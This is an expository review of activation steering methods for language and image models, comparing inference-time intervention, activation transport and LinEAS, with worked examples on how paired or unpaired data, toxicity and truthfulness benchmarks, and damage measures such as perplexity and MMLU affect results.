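# Steering language and image models with unpaired data: inference-time intervention, activation transport and their paired-data rivals

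## What steering is, and what makes its data paired or unpaired

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a trained generative model produces by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The model's weights, the parameters set by training, stay the same, so a user can adjust the edit's strength or switch it off. Researchers have used steering to make language models less toxic and more truthful, and to make image generators use a particular style or leave out unwanted objects. Steering is attractive largely because fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of labelled data and computing, while a steering edit can be made from a few hundred example sentences, and sometimes from a few dozen.

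Steering methods differ in what they require of those sentences. Some work with two sets collected separately, such as toxic comments and harmless ones. Others need pairs, each made up of a toxic sentence and a version of it with the toxicity removed. These pairs take more work to produce, and it isn't clear that they always lead to better steering.

### Inside the model

A language model that continues whatever prompt it receives may occasionally write something abusive. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. A classifier flagged about 4% of the model's continuations as toxic.

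Suppose the prompt is "The man at the next table turned round and". A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

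Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector. The running total across layers is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other tokens, so a verb late in the sentence can depend on "the man" near its start. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result. Each layer has many heads, and each head works with a much shorter vector (128 numbers in Llama 2-7B), which the layer converts back to full width and adds to the stream.

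Since the model already works by addition, steering can add one more term. The usual edit replaces an activation *a* with *a* + λ*s*, where *s* is the steering vector and λ is the strength. A common way to get *s*, called the difference of means, is to run toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract the toxic average from the non-toxic one. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, a toxic average of (3, 1) and a non-toxic average of (1, 2) give *s* = (−2, 1). An activation of (3.5, 0.5) that would have led to an insult then moves to (1.5, 1.5) at strength 1, or to (2.5, 1.0) at strength 0.5. The program running the model repeats the addition for every new token.

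Each token in a sentence has its own activation, so researchers must choose which ones to use. Some methods keep only the activation at the last token. Rodríguez and colleagues average over all tokens, and for image generators they average over positions in the image.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly concrete explanation of why adding numbers in the middle of a network changes the words at the end. Each number in an activation multiplies one column of the next weight matrix, so raising the number adds more of that column to everything downstream, and different columns make different output tokens more likely. Feng, Li and colleagues tested this on a single attention head in layer 27 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, using yes/no questions. Steering one of the head's 128 numbers made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely on a question whose answer was yes,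 and steering that number alone raised accuracy over the whole question set from 70.5% to 74.5%. Other numbers in the same head promoted irrelevant or wrong tokens. A steering vector changes all of these numbers together, so it usually causes some unwanted change as well as the wanted one.

In the running example, the edit shifts probability away from "called" and "spat" and towards "asked" and "smiled". Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early shift can lead to a very different sentence.

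### Two piles or matched pairs

The source set holds examples of the behaviour to move away from, and the target set holds examples of the behaviour to move toward. For toxicity reduction, these are toxic and non-toxic sentences. A matched pair is two examples that differ only in the trait of interest. Data are unpaired when the two sets were collected separately and no sentence in one has a counterpart in the other. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses unpaired data for its method, LinEAS, taking 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from a public collection of labelled online comments.

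| Kind of data | Source sentence | Target sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | "Shut up, you stupid old fool." | "The ferry leaves from the north pier at noon." |
| Matched pair | "Thanks for the advice, you idiot." | "Thanks for the advice, my friend." |

The sentences in the first row differ in toxicity, but also in topic, length and whether they address anyone. Averaging over many sentences removes the accidental differences but not the systematic ones. If toxic comments tend to be short and harmless ones long, a difference of means will capture greater length as well as lower toxicity. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as things a difference of means can pick up in this way, and adds that imbalances can remain even after a deliberate attempt to balance the data. The sentences in the second row are matched so that topic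 and wording cancel in the difference.

How well they cancel depends on the pair. Braun shows two kinds. In the multiple-choice kind, both texts contain the same question and options and differ only in the letter of the chosen answer, so they match about as closely as two contrasting texts can. In the free-form kind, one speaker is happy because it is sunny and the other is not happy because it is raining. The weather changes along with the mood, so a vector from such pairs could also encode a little about the weather.

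### From set labels to reward models

Pairing is one step on a longer scale of supervision, by which machine-learning researchers mean the information that people attach to training examples. From weakest to strongest:

1. Set labels only. Someone knows that this sentence is toxic and that one is not. This is weak supervision, and it is all that unpaired methods have.
2. Matched pairs. Someone also knows what the toxic sentence would look like without its toxicity, and so which features the method should leave alone.
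3. Preferred outputs. For a given prompt, someone has judged one response better than another. The data now bear directly on what the model ought to answer.
4. A reward or scoring model. It can grade any output, including ones the model invents during training that no person has seen.

A reward model, at the top of the scale, usually has to be fine-tuned on a large dataset of preferences, the step below it. Chai, Mitra and colleagues, in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, try to avoid this by steering activations with only a few preference examples. In toxicity work, a ready-made classifier can serve as the reward model. As a baseline for LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning, using as the reward model the same classifier that later scored the test. They treat this baseline as a strong rival with an unfair advantage, which seems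 right.

The scale ranks data by how much they specify about the desired output, not by how well they control for other differences. A preferred response may differ from a rejected one in length, tone and content at once, and such a pair isolates a single trait less well than a matched pair does. Data can also be paired without being labelled. For comparison, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tests a technique that uses a true and a false answer to the same question, without labels showing which is which.

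### What papers mean by a "pair"

The steering literature uses "pair" for several different things, so a reader who takes the word literally will misclassify some methods. Inference-time intervention (ITI), introduced by Li and colleagues, learns from 5,918 of what they call question-and-answer pairs. Each is a question joined to one answer, with a label for true or false. Each question appears with about three true and four false answers, so the true and false sets cover the same topics, but no true answer is matched with a particular false one. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise write of "pairs of samples" in their activation transport paper, although the toxic and non-toxic sentences are drawn independently.

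Usage in 2026 is even looser. Feng and colleagues define a contrastive pair strictly, as a positive example with a matched negative, then state that ITI and contrastive activation addition (CAA), a method built on matched pairs, both rely on such pairs. Their own pairs vary by task. For commonsense questions, they join one question to a right and a wrong answer, which is a properly matched pair. For a human-preference task, they join one prompt to a preferred response and a worse one, which belongs one step higher on the scale.

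Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) use the word "pair" most loosely, in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. Their "contrastive pairs" are unpaired data, made by matching two pools at random. For toxicity, one pool holds text scoring at or above the 60th percentile and the other holds text at or below the 40th. For hallucination and sycophancy, they start with a dataset of ready-made contrastive pairs, split it into two pools, and rematch them at random. They then apply CAA, which averages the differences across pairs, and that average is the same however the sentences are matched.

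*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) is harder to classify as paired or unpaired. It starts with separate positive and negative datasets and matches each positive activation to the most similar negative one, so several positives may share a negative. The matched activations are similar, but nobody wrote the underlying examples as counterparts.

The meaning of "unpaired" also varies. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *LinEAS* explains unpaired data as data "without explicit preference", which contrasts them with preferred outputs rather than matched pairs. A workable test for paired data is whether someone produced or chose each example's partner to differ from it only in the trait in question. Braun writes that most steering methods learn from paired samples, but that claim is hard to interpret when the terms are used so loosely.

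### Measuring the effect and the damage

Most toxicity experiments use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of roughly 100,000 texts. Experimenters sample 1,000 prompts, let the model continue them, and report the percentage of continuations that a classifier flags as toxic. The Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset (TET) has 2,546 prompts and is a much harsher test. In the LinEAS experiments of Rodríguez and colleagues, unsteered Qwen-7B produced toxic text 3.9% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts and 25.2% of the time on TET.

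The choice of scorer matters about as much as the choice of prompts. In Rodríguez and colleagues' activation transport experiments, a RoBERTa-based classifier flagged 4.2% of unsteered Gemma2-2B's continuations as toxic, while the figure was 13.4% when the language model Llama3-8B-instruct was the judge. Toxicity percentages can therefore be compared within one set-up but rarely between set-ups. Feng and colleagues use a third scorer, Google's Perspective API, and report a detoxification score on which higher is better.

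The usual test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. In its multiple-choice track, the model assigns a probability to each candidate answer. MC1 is the share of questions on which a true answer gets the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability assigned to all the true answers combined. In the generation track, the model writes its own answer. It could score perfectly on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so the main metric for that track multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

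Toxicity scores have a similar loophole, because a classifier finds nothing toxic in incoherent text. In LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues applied CAA to every layer of DeepSeek-7B, and the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 4.3% to 0.07%. This was the best score in their comparison, but the model was no longer producing coherent language. They discard the result, noting that "random sentences are not toxic".

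The failure was visible in two further measures, perplexity and MMLU accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 14 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. DeepSeek-7B's perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences rose from 8.5 to over 1,000. Its accuracy on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions across many subjects, fell from 48% to 23%, where blind guessing would score 25%.

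Two perplexity measurements are easy to confuse. The first is the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia, which measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The second is the perplexity that a different, unsteered model assigns to the steered model's output, which measures how closely that output resembles ordinary text. Rodríguez and colleagues report both for activation transport, using Mistral-7B to score the output.

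Strong steering risks this kind of damage, and Braun offers two likely reasons. A large shift can push activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, causing those layers to produce incoherent text. The steering direction may also overlap with directions for unrelated features, so that steering changes those features too. Some losses don't show up in either perplexity or MMLU. For example, Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering made a model's responses less varied, which is a drawback when someone wants many different outputs from one prompt.

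So a toxicity figure should be reported with a measure of damage to the model, preferably with a limit on that damage set in advance. In their toxicity comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each adjustable method and kept the one that gave the lowest toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point.

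## The case for unpaired data: inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI) in June 2023 to make LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, answer questions more truthfully. The papers on activation transport and LinEAS both use it as a baseline. Li and colleagues argued that a model's activations often indicate that an answer is false even as the model writes it, and that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to find this information and steer with it. If they are right, a model can be steered toward truthfulness without anyone writing matched pairs.

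### How ITI works

ITI edits the outputs of attention heads. Li and colleagues built it from their 5,918 labelled TruthfulQA answers in five steps:

1. Join each answer to its question, run the text through the model, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers.
2. For each head, train a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones using those 128 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true.
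3. Test every classifier on answers that were not in its training data, and keep the K heads whose classifiers score best.
4. For each of these heads, find a direction θ that points from false answers towards true ones, and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.
5. While the model generates text, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every new token, where α is the strength.

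In symbols, if *x* is a token's vector in the residual stream and *a*ₕ is the output of head *h*, the attention part of a steered layer computes

*x*′ = *x* + Σₕ *Q*ₕ(*a*ₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

Here *Q*ₕ is the matrix that converts a head's 128 numbers back to full width, and θₕ is zero for every head outside the best K. Without the term α σₕ θₕ, the formula describes the layer's usual computation.

For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues chose K = 48 heads and α = 15. A shift of fifteen standard deviations is very large, since activations are rarely more than three or four from their average. The model presumably still works because ITI doesn't shift the other 976 heads.

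### Shared questions without partners

None of these steps uses the fact that several answers belong to the same question, so ITI counts as an unpaired method. Still, the shared questions make its true and false sets closer in topic than two sets of online comments would be. If every question had exactly three true and four false answers, each question would make up the same fraction of both sets, and its topic would cancel in the difference of means, as it does with matched pairs. The real numbers vary from question to question, so the cancellation is only approximate. Traits of the answers themselves don't cancel. If true answers began with "No" more often than false ones, for example, the direction would partly reflect that difference.

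TruthfulQA is therefore a fairly easy test of unpaired data. A method that does well on it may not do well with toxic and harmless comments about unrelated subjects.

### Classifier weights or difference of means

Li and colleagues tried two ways of getting θ in step 4. ITI-C uses the weights of the head's classifier from step 2, and ITI-M uses the difference of means. Both directions point roughly from false to true, but they can differ a lot when some activations vary more than others.

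In an invented example, a head has two numbers, and true answers average one unit higher than false answers on both. The first number has a standard deviation of 3 within each set and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Because the first is noisier, a good classifier gives it little weight. For independent, bell-shaped activations, the best weights are the difference in means divided by the variance, which gives 1/9 and 1. ITI-C would therefore push the second number nine times as far as the first, while ITI-M would push both equally.

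The classifier's weights separate the two sets better, but steering aims to make a new activation resemble those of true answers, and in this example true answers are higher on both numbers. ITI-C produces a combination that is easy to classify as true but may not look much like anything the model computes for a true answer.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Li and colleagues compared steering directions for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA's generation track. One rival direction came from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which learns from unlabelled pairs.

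| Direction | What the method learns from | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | Nothing | 30.5% |
| CCS | Pairs without labels | 33.4% |
| Classifier weights (ITI-C) | Labels without pairs | 34.8% |
| Difference of means (ITI-M) | Labels without pairs | 42.3% |

ITI-M gained 11.8 points over the unsteered model and ITI-C gained 4.3, although both used the same labelled answers. The choice of direction mattered more here than the choice between ITI-C and a pair-based method.

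The pair-based direction, CCS, gained least in the table, but it was also found without labels, whereas ITI used labelled examples that weren't paired. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of labels. A fair test would give both methods labels and vary only whether the examples were written as counterparts. The absolute scores come from a small model from early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

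ITI's most striking result was raising the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. When Li and colleagues applied directions learned from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, which test general knowledge, accuracy rose by only about one to five points. This is limited evidence that the directions capture more than the quirks of TruthfulQA.

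"Inference-Time Intervention" also reports that as α increases, the model becomes more truthful partly by declining to answer, and "I have no comment" becomes more common. Truthfulness multiplied by informativeness therefore rises at first and then falls. The best value of α depends on how harmful an evasive answer is in the application.

### Do models know more than they say?

Li and colleagues report that the best classifier can tell true answers from false ones about 83% of the time, while the model gives good answers only about 30% of the time. They argue that the model already has the information but fails to use it, so a small change inside the network should be enough to improve its answers. This would also explain why ITI needs so few labels, since they only have to locate knowledge that the model acquired in training.

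The gap is smaller than it appears from the two numbers. TruthfulQA has about three true answers for every four false ones, so a classifier that always answered "false" would be right about 57% of the time. The tasks also differ, because the classifier judges a finished answer that someone else wrote, while the model has to produce its own. People, too, find it easier to recognise a right answer than to think of one.

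A more serious objection is that a direction can be good for reading activations but useless for changing behaviour. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can back out of dead ends. Linear classifiers then predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a solution. This means that a randomly chosen correct solution scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 94% of the time.

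Steering along these directions barely helped. On 256 test problems, steering attention heads with a difference of means corrected five answers and spoiled four at best. Steering all 22 heads with classifier weights corrected three and spoiled seven. Nwadike and colleagues also trained a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely, and at best it corrected five and spoiled three. More frequent steering mostly increased the number of spoiled answers.

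This doesn't refute ITI, because the model is tiny and the task is very different. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, where a model may well have seen both the myth and the correction in training, and steering only has to make it favor the correction. In the arithmetic puzzle, the model has to calculate the right answer, and adding a fixed vector can't do that calculation. I think Li and colleagues' argument holds best where the model has already learned the right answer.

 

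Simpler methods may also extract the same knowledge. Researchers at Anthropic compared honesty techniques and found that honesty steering and truth probing both did worse than plain prompting and fine-tuning. Asking a model whether its own statements were true detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82.

### Results on newer models

*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of steering as a way of adapting models, reports that attention-head interventions raise truthfulness while preserving general benchmark performance. Later tests of ITI cast doubt on whether this holds generally.

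*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference-of-means version on TruthfulQA with newer models and found that it lowered their scores. MC1 accuracy fell from 39.5% to 30.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language-model judge rated 76% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's free-form answers truthful before steering and 57% after.

The small transfer gains have not replicated well either. On Llama 2-7B, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, found that ITI barely changed the MMLU score (38.5% to 38.6%), slightly lowered the score on ARC's science questions, and raised the OpenBookQA score by about three points. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, used ITI as a baseline on three 7-billion-parameter models. Compared with no steering, it lowered scores by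 two to three points on MMLU and six to seven on CommonsenseQA, and made no difference on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. On multiple-choice mathematics, Mistral-7B fell from 44.9% to 27.6% with ITI.

Most of the researchers who report poor results for ITI, including Miao and colleagues, were promoting rival methods, and a baseline rarely gets as much tuning as the new method. Still, the losses in mathematics fit the arithmetic-puzzle results, since steering towards "truth" helps little when the model has to calculate.

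### Better heads and more tokens

Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on the newer models because of grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share part of their computation. Their own results suggest at least as strongly that the cause is step 3, the choice of heads. REAL keeps ITI's difference of means but picks different heads, and it raised MC1 on the same two models to 45.6% and 42.1%, well above the unsteered scores.

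To rank the heads, REAL trains a small network on each one. The network compresses the head's activations into a short sequence of codes and learns to push the codes for true and false answers apart. REAL then scores each head by how well its codes separate the two on held-out data. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 highest-scoring heads hardly overlapped with the 48 that ITI chose. REAL also steers the more relevant heads harder, but this seems to matter little at ITI's usual setting. With 48 heads on Llama 2-7B-Chat, MC1 was 37.0% with the weighting and 36.9% without it.

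Hoscilowicz and colleagues had already changed the same step more simply. Their non-linear ITI replaces each linear classifier with a small neural network with one hidden layer. Larger networks did worse, probably because they overfitted the limited data. Non-linear ITI also averages activations over the last four tokens to choose heads and over the last six to compute the direction, instead of using only the last token.

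| Llama 2-7B on TruthfulQA | MC1 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.5% |
| ITI | 36.4% |
| ITI with non-linear classifiers only | 40.8% |
| ITI with several tokens only | 43.0% |
| Both changes | 50.2% |

Averaging over tokens helped more than the better classifier, which suggests that ITI lost useful information by using only the end of each answer. Hoscilowicz and colleagues chose how many tokens to average based on TruthfulQA scores, so some of the gain may come from tuning to the benchmark. But the combined method also beat ordinary ITI by two to four points on ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA.

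Non-linear classifiers may not be better in general. Miao and colleagues found that networks with one to three hidden layers did 0.5 to 0.75 points worse than linear ones. However, their method, CORAL, uses classifiers for a different task, predicting how far the model's probability for each answer is from the ideal. It then corrects the probabilities directly instead of editing activations.

REAL and non-linear ITI both improved on ITI with the same kind of labelled answers and no matched pairs. At least part of ITI's weakness therefore came from how it used its data, rather than from the lack of pairs.

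### How hard to push, and when

ITI applies the same shift at every token of every answer, whether or not the model was about to say something false. Zhan and colleagues show that the useful range of strengths can be narrow. With 48 heads steered in Llama 2-7B-Chat, ITI's MC1 score was 30.5% at strength 1, reached 35.2% at strength 10, and fell to 21.9% at strength 30. Steering too many heads also lowered the score, from 31.4% with ten heads to 17.8% with all 1,024 in a separate test. The model can't reply "I have no comment" in a multiple-choice test, so the evasiveness that Li and colleagues described can't explain these losses.

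Several extensions therefore make the shift conditional. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) intervenes only on some samples and adapts the strength to each. On Llama 2-7B-Chat, its truthfulness and multiple-choice scores kept improving as the strength and number of heads increased, so leaving some answers alone seems to allow stronger intervention on the rest, although informativeness still fell. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) checks each step of the model's reasoning and corrects the attention heads only when it detects an error.

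These methods address the right problem but are less simple than ITI. A conditional method needs a detector as well as a direction, and its results depend on how often the detector is wrong.

### Which ITI do later papers test?

Zhan, Hoscilowicz and their colleagues all test the difference of means. In the papers that compare ITI with activation transport and LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues instead run ITI-C, the variant that did much worse in the original experiments. They explain in the activation transport paper that ITI-M, CAA and their own Mean-AcT all shift activations by a difference of means, so they use Mean-AcT to represent the whole family.

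ITI-M and Mean-AcT use the same formula, but the rest of the procedure differs. ITI-M reads the last token and edits a few dozen selected heads, by an amount measured in standard deviations. Mean-AcT averages over all tokens, edits every activation in the chosen layers, and recalculates each layer's shift after steering the layers before it. The results for non-linear ITI suggest that using more tokens can by itself raise the score by several points. A good score for Mean-AcT is therefore weak evidence of how ITI-M would have done.

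In the activation transport paper's TruthfulQA tests, ITI-C raised MC1 from 21.1% to 24.5% on Gemma2-2B and from 25.5% to 30.1% on Llama3-8B, while Mean-AcT reached 25.1% and 32.9%. The difference of means came out ahead, as it had in 2023, but by less than three points. These figures don't separate the effect of the direction from that of the tokens and layers used.

ITI-C also needed a lot of tuning. The best intervention strength was 2 for truthfulness on both models, about 5 for making Gemma2-2B write about a given concept, and 8 for reducing that model's toxicity. ITI-C worked best on feed-forward layers for truthfulness and on attention layers for toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues again searched for a suitable strength when they tested ITI-C against LinEAS. A user with a new task would have to repeat that search, and avoiding it is one of the main aims of activation transport.

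## The case for unpaired data: activation transport

ITI adds the same vector to an activation whatever its value. In their paper on activation transport (AcT, ICLR 2025), Rodríguez and colleagues argue against this because a constant shift can push activations outside the range that the later layers were trained on, which may weaken the steering and damage the text. AcT instead moves the source activations so that their distribution matches that of the target activations. The unmodified model produces those target activations whenever it reads a harmless sentence, so its later layers should be able to handle them.

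A constant shift can make two distributions match only if they have the same shape. Rodríguez and colleagues found that Gemma2-2B's activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences differed in standard deviation as well as in mean, so a shift alone can't make them match.

It is less clear how much harm the mismatch does. LLaMA-7B still wrote usable answers after ITI's very large shifts, but ITI edits only a few dozen heads. AcT edits every activation in the layers it steers, so there is more reason to keep each one within its usual range.

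### Matching by rank

AcT is based on optimal transport, which studies how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least movement. Here, movement is measured by the squared distance that each value moves. The problem is hard in many dimensions, but in one dimension it can be solved by sorting both sets of values and matching them by rank. The smallest source value goes to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on.

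Suppose one activation has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four toxic sentences, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four harmless ones. Matching by rank sends 2 to 1 and 4 to 2, and the squared distances of these two moves sum to 1 + 4 = 5. If the two matches cross, so that 2 stays at 2 and 4 goes to 1, the sum is 0 + 9 = 9. Uncrossing two matches never increases the sum, so matching by rank gives the smallest one.

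For whole distributions, the same rule becomes

*T*(*a*) = *Q*(*F*(*a*))

where *F*(*a*) is the fraction of source values at or below *a*, and *Q* returns the target value that has the same fraction of target values at or below it. An activation higher than 75% of those from toxic sentences moves to the level that exceeds 75% of those from harmless sentences.

AcT doesn't need matched pairs because it pairs activation values by rank, so nobody has to know what a toxic sentence would look like without its toxicity. Shuffling either set of sentences doesn't change the result, because AcT sorts the values before pairing them. The paired sentences needn't be related in meaning. Ranks differ from one activation to the next, so the same toxic sentence may be paired with a sentence about ferries on one activation and a sentence about tax returns on another.

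Rank matching assumes that steering should keep the activations in order, so that the sentence with the highest activation before steering still has the highest afterwards. We could test this assumption with real pairs. If someone rewrote the four toxic sentences by hand, the harmless version of the sentence at 8 might be at 1, and the harmless version of the sentence at 2 might be at 4. The rewritten set would still have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, so rank matching would reproduce the set exactly but give every sentence the wrong value. We can't detect this error from unpaired data, because they contain only the two distributions.

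### Fitting a straight line

Storing *F* and *Q* for every activation would take a lot of memory. AcT can steer 52 layers of one type in Gemma2-2B, each with 2,304 activations, so it would need about 120,000 maps for these layers alone. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore replace each rank-based map with a straight line, *T*(*a*) = ω*a* + β, and call this version Linear-AcT.

The line comes from ordinary least squares on the sorted values. Write *a*₍ᵢ₎ and *b*₍ᵢ₎ for the *i*-th smallest source and target values, and *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ for the two averages. Linear-AcT chooses ω and β to minimise

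Σᵢ (*b*₍ᵢ₎ − ω*a*₍ᵢ₎ − β)²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = *m*ᵦ − ω*m*ₐ, so the line passes through both averages. With ã₍ᵢ₎ = *a*₍ᵢ₎ − *m*ₐ and b̃₍ᵢ₎ = *b*₍ᵢ₎ − *m*ᵦ for the centred values, the sum becomes Σᵢ (b̃₍ᵢ₎ − ωã₍ᵢ₎)². Setting its derivative with respect to ω to zero then gives

ω = Σᵢ ã₍ᵢ₎b̃₍ᵢ₎ / Σᵢ ã₍ᵢ₎²

In the example, the centred source values are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the centred target values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their products sum to 10 and the squared source values sum to 20, so ω is 10/20 = 0.5. The intercept is 2.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. Mean-AcT, the simpler version, fixes ω at 1 and adds the difference of means, which here is −2.5.

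| Source value | Target value of the same rank | After Linear-AcT | After Mean-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Both methods match the target average, but Mean-AcT keeps the source set's wide spread, so two of its four values fall outside the target range of 1 to 4.

A preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the squared target values in the denominator, where the squared source values should be. That formula doesn't minimise the stated sum. In the example it gives a slope of 10/5 = 2, which would double the spread instead of halving it. The version published at ICLR has the correct formula.

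For bell-shaped distributions, the exact transport map is a straight line whose slope is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. The fitted slope is that ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists. Sorted lists usually correlate strongly, so the two slopes are close unless the distributions have very different shapes.

Sorting is essential to this fit. Without it, 2, 4, 6 and 8 could be paired with 3, 1, 4 and 2. The products would then cancel, the slope would be zero, and the map would send every toxic sentence to 2.5, the target average, erasing the differences between them.

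### What matching one activation at a time leaves out

AcT matches the distribution of each activation separately, which is weaker than matching their joint distribution. For example, two activations might each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, always with the same sign in toxic sentences and opposite signs in harmless ones. Each activation then has the same distribution in both sets, so Linear-AcT leaves both unchanged, although a classifier using both activations could separate the sets perfectly. Rodríguez and colleagues list treating activations independently among the simplifications they made to save computation and memory, and they suggest using joint distributions as future work.

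When data is scarce, the simplification can also be more accurate than a complete comparison. A layer with 2,304 activations has more than 2.6 million correlations between pairs of activations, and a few hundred sentences are too few to estimate them reliably. Maiorca (2026), one of the LinEAS researchers, reports in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that summing one-dimensional distances gave more reliable estimates and better steering than the Sinkhorn divergence, which compares all dimensions at once.

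A linear map also can't reproduce every distribution. If harmless sentences formed two clusters on some activation and toxic ones formed only one, shifting and stretching the toxic cluster couldn't split it in two. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations in current models have a single peak, so this probably matters less than the missing correlations.

A more serious problem is that Linear-AcT can pick up accidental differences between the two sets, in spread as well as in average. Sorting removes the need for paired examples, but the sets still have to be comparable. If the harmless sentences came from a travel forum and the toxic ones from all over the internet, activations related to topic would vary less in the harmless set. Their fitted slopes would then be below 1, and steering would narrow the model's range of topics as well as reduce its toxicity.

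Rodríguez and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their image experiments because they make the target prompts by adding style words to the source captions. AcT doesn't use information about which prompt came from which caption, but the two sets cover the same subjects. These experiments therefore show how well an unpaired method works with unusually well-balanced data.

### From one activation to a whole model

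Linear-AcT builds its maps one layer at a time:

1. Run the source and target sentences through the model, usually a few hundred of each, and average every activation over the tokens of a sentence.
2. At the first layer to be steered, fit ω and β for each activation.
3. Switch those maps on, run the sentences through the model again, and fit the maps for the next layer.
4. Repeat until every chosen layer has its maps.

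Fitting every layer at once on the original activations would be quicker, but it could overcorrect. If the maps in layer 5 have already removed most of the difference between the sets, maps for layer 6 fitted to the full difference will change the activations too much. In practice, when Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two procedures on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, fitting the layers in turn gave a toxicity rate less than 0.1 percentage points lower than fitting them all at once, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs.

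In their formal definition, the target sentences also pass through the maps from earlier layers, so from the second layer onward the maps are fitted to activations that are already partly steered. This fits poorly with the aim of reproducing what the unmodified model does on harmless text, and LinEAS drops this step.

Averaging over tokens seems to protect the model's general abilities. In a test on Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT with averaging left MMLU accuracy at 51.9%, close to the unsteered 53.1%. Accuracy fell to 48.5% when it used only the last token, 47.0% with the highest value in the sentence and 45.9% with the lowest. Using only the last token did, however, give slightly lower toxicity.

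Averaging may distort the slopes, however. Linear-AcT measures spread across sentence averages and then rescales individual tokens, but averages over long sentences vary less than averages over short ones. If toxic comments had 10 tokens, harmless ones had 40, and the tokens were independent, the harmless averages would have half the spread even if individual tokens had the same distribution in both sets. Linear-AcT would then fit a slope of 0.5 solely because of the difference in length. Tokens in real sentences depend on one another, so the distortion would be smaller, but it might not disappear.

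### Which values to move

A line fitted to a few hundred sentences is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few examples. So when Rodríguez and colleagues use AcT to remove a trait, they move an activation only if it lies between the lowest and highest values in the source set. This restriction is most useful when the source values are less spread out than the target values, because the line's slope is then above 1 and would move an unusually high activation even further out. They drop the restriction when adding a trait.

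Tests on Gemma2-2B support this choice. Rodríguez and colleagues tried a series of ranges, starting with the middle fifth of the source values. Among the settings that kept the rise in Wikipedia perplexity below one point, Linear-AcT removed the most toxicity with the full observed range. Removing the limit raised perplexity further.

However, the restriction creates an abrupt cutoff. In the worked example, an activation of 8 moves to 4, while an activation of 8.1 stays where it is. If high values went with severe toxicity, the most extreme cases would not be steered. The restriction also makes the map nonlinear, so a user can't merge it into the weights of the preceding linear layer. Without the restriction, a user can merge Linear-AcT this way when the strength is fixed, and steering then adds no work at run time.

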